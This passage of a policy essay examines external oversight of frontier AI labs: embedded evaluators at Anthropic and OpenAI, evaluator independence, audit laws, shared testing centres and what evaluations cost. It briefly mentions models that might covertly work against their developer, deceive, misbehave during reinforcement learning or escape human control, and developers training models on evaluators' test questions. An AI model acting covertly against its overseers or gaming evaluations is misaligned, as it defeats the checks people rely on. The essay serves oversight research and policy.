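Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. It is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six METR employees in its offices have the highest tier and can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may question the redactions in public.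 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
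| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (six weeks) | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will help to monitor and debug | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

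thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check was the first job on Amodei's list. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an independent assessment of it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) carries the story, along with OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation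 has sued OpenAI.)

Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but a warning from a single engineer with no documents might never reach the public.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised but are much better than what evaluators used to get. In 2025, Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Apollo now has four months, and OpenAI says assessors will get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their work requires them (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four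 firms*).

### Whether embedded staff adopt the host's outlook

Evaluators who work in the same building as the people they assess may come to share their idea of what is normal. After three months of eating lunch with the company's engineers, an evaluator may start to see a worry as naive if all the engineers do. The programmes are too new for anyone to have measured this.

The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August, in a project that McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, called separate from the embedding pledge. The resulting report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who had simply absorbed Anthropic's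 view would probably not have written the second finding, though 11 weeks is a short time to absorb it.

The usual way to protect evaluators' independence is to rotate them. Large banks have teams of resident government examiners whose members rotate, as the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomes METR's access but thinks that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Frequent rotation adds to their workload, since each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. An evaluation organization could replace half the team at a time and have a colleague who never works on site review every draft.

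Either way, the evaluator needs people who are hard to find. Barnes writes that METR has to compete with the leading developers for staff. If five developers each had six embedded evaluators and replaced half of them every six months, the arrangement would require 30 new evaluators a year and 30 at any time, compared with AVERI's total planned staff of 14.

### The security cost of wider access

Each outside organisation with deep access is another place from which a developer's secrets could be stolen. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten organisations would be about 18%.

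Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the company's premises, and logs of who opened which file. They would also give evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. An evaluator might only need to question the model after a minor update, but might need to examine its internal workings when a release depends on the result. These precautions take up the time of the developer's staff, which matters even to a rich company.

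Evaluators need privacy too, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could train its model to answer them, and one that sees the evaluator's searches learns what the evaluator suspects. METR's team at Anthropic works on company equipment, so METR's agreement with the company should specify who may look at the team's files and searches.

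### Audits required by law

When evaluations are voluntary, a company can stop giving evaluators access. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits. An auditor also has less reason to soften a report to keep future access if the law guarantees it.

Making audits compulsory isn't enough, since Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory and still unreliable. A good audit law would also specify who assigns the auditor, who pays them, and who repeats some of their work to check it.

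A harder problem is that nobody has agreed on what an auditor should check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor in 2028 may be able to confirm that a company followed its own framework without knowing whether the framework works, and the company could then advertise that it had passed. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic within the AI safety community, argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping the AI companies.

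*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how much a passed audit means. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would also state when their conclusions expire, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit would therefore need updates during the year.

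The same proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would help keep out firms that approve everything, but it might also keep out small evaluators with unusual methods, whose mistakes are the least likely to match everyone else's. A licence limited to one kind of test would reduce that risk.

The Illinois requirement may not survive until 2028 in its present form. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's leaked federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Another federal bill could do the same. The requirement already exempts small developers, but their customers can ask for more testing than the law requires. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy any chatbot unless an outsider had tested the version it would use.

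### Shared testing and specialisation

Small organisations can recover some of their assessment capacity by sharing staff. Suppose ten companies sell medical chatbots, and each would need a clinician and an engineer who together cost $300,000 a year. A shared centre with two clinicians and two engineers would cost each company $60,000 a year, and its staff could spend about five weeks a year on each product.

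If ten products passed the centre's tests, they would still have had only one assessor, but the centre would at least have tested what each company sells. Each company should keep one person who understands its product well enough to challenge the results.

A new centre wouldn't have to write all its own tests. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for third-party evaluators on running existing automated tests. Those tests mostly measure what a model can do, so the centre would still need people who can attack a product's safeguards.

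Governments could pay for such centres and give them classified weapons information that a private laboratory couldn't obtain. But a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may be reluctant to embarrass them, so the centres should be able to publish without a minister's approval.

Specialising costs less than the other options. A nonprofit with ten staff that covers eight risks has about one person for each, and probably can't assess any of them properly. It could put all ten on biological weapons and state that it has no position on the rest. METR took a similar approach in its pilot assessment of AI agents inside four developers. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject, and some risks may attract no specialist. A public list of who examines each risk would show which ones nobody covers.

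### A statement with every position

A follower that defers without saying so may need a reason to be open about it more than it needs money or access. It could publish a short statement with each safety position, covering what it examined, what it took from others and where it disagrees.

METR has disclosed some of the limits on its reviews of Anthropic. In a 2025 review, it listed the private evidence it used (internal documents, written answers and interviews) and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on that evidence. In the updated version of a 2026 review, METR wrote that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave some information out. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

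A small nonprofit could manage something much shorter:

> We agree with the developer that Model X, in the version released on March 3, gives a novice little help in making a biological weapon. Our staff biologist spent six days reading the system card and 40 test transcripts, which the developer selected. We ran no tests. We took the danger threshold and the definition of a novice from the developer's framework. We also relied on the developer's statement that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, which we could not check. We disagree with its decision not to test people who have some laboratory training, and we take no position on the risk they pose. A foundation that owns shares in the developer provides 12% of our income. This statement no longer applies if the developer retrains the model or changes its filters.

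An organisation that adopted the developer's position without examining the evidence could say so. Few will volunteer this, so before counting an endorsement, legislators and funders may have to ask the organisation to state whether it examined the evidence.

The form should accept "none" under disagreements, so nobody has to invent one for show. The disagreement in the example matters because the nonprofit withholds agreement about a whole group of people.

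### What one test and five endorsements cost

Suppose again that a leading developer has called a model safe, leaving a 2.4% chance that it is hazardous. A funder who wants a better answer has several options.

METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic gives an idea of what an in-depth assessment costs. It involved about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the staff time cost about $210,000. Computing could add as much as $400,000, the amount OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. The total is near the low end of the $200,000 to $5 million that Open Philanthropy expected to give each evaluation project in 2025. A laboratory trial with human volunteers would probably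 cost more.

The table assumes that an endorsement takes two days of work by a policy officer who costs $200,000 a year, and that a careful review takes two specialists four weeks and catches half of the developer's mistakes. It also assumes that the independent test is as accurate as the developer's and that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

| What the funder pays for | Rough cost | Chance of a hazard if everyone says "safe" |
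|---|---|---|
| Five endorsements from organisations that examine nothing | $8,000 | 2.4% |
| One careful review of the developer's evidence | $60,000 | 1.2% |
| Five organisations that each test one model in five, at random, and otherwise copy | $210,000 to $610,000 on average | 1.1% |
| One independent test | $210,000 to $610,000 | 0.55% |

Together, the five occasional testers spend as much on average as the single independent one, because each tests one model in five. They achieve less because nobody coordinates them. All five copy the developer on 33% of models, and two or more test the same model 26% of the time. If they published what they had examined, readers would know which models nobody had tested, and the five could agree to take turns.

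The review is the best value for a funder with little money. A second independent test is harder to justify. Out of 1,000 models, the first test catches 16 of the 20 hazardous ones that the developer missed and rejects 81 harmless ones. The second test costs the same, catches about 3 of the remaining 4 and rejects another 73 harmless models. Unless the possible harm is very large, a funder who can afford two tests would probably do better to test two models once each.
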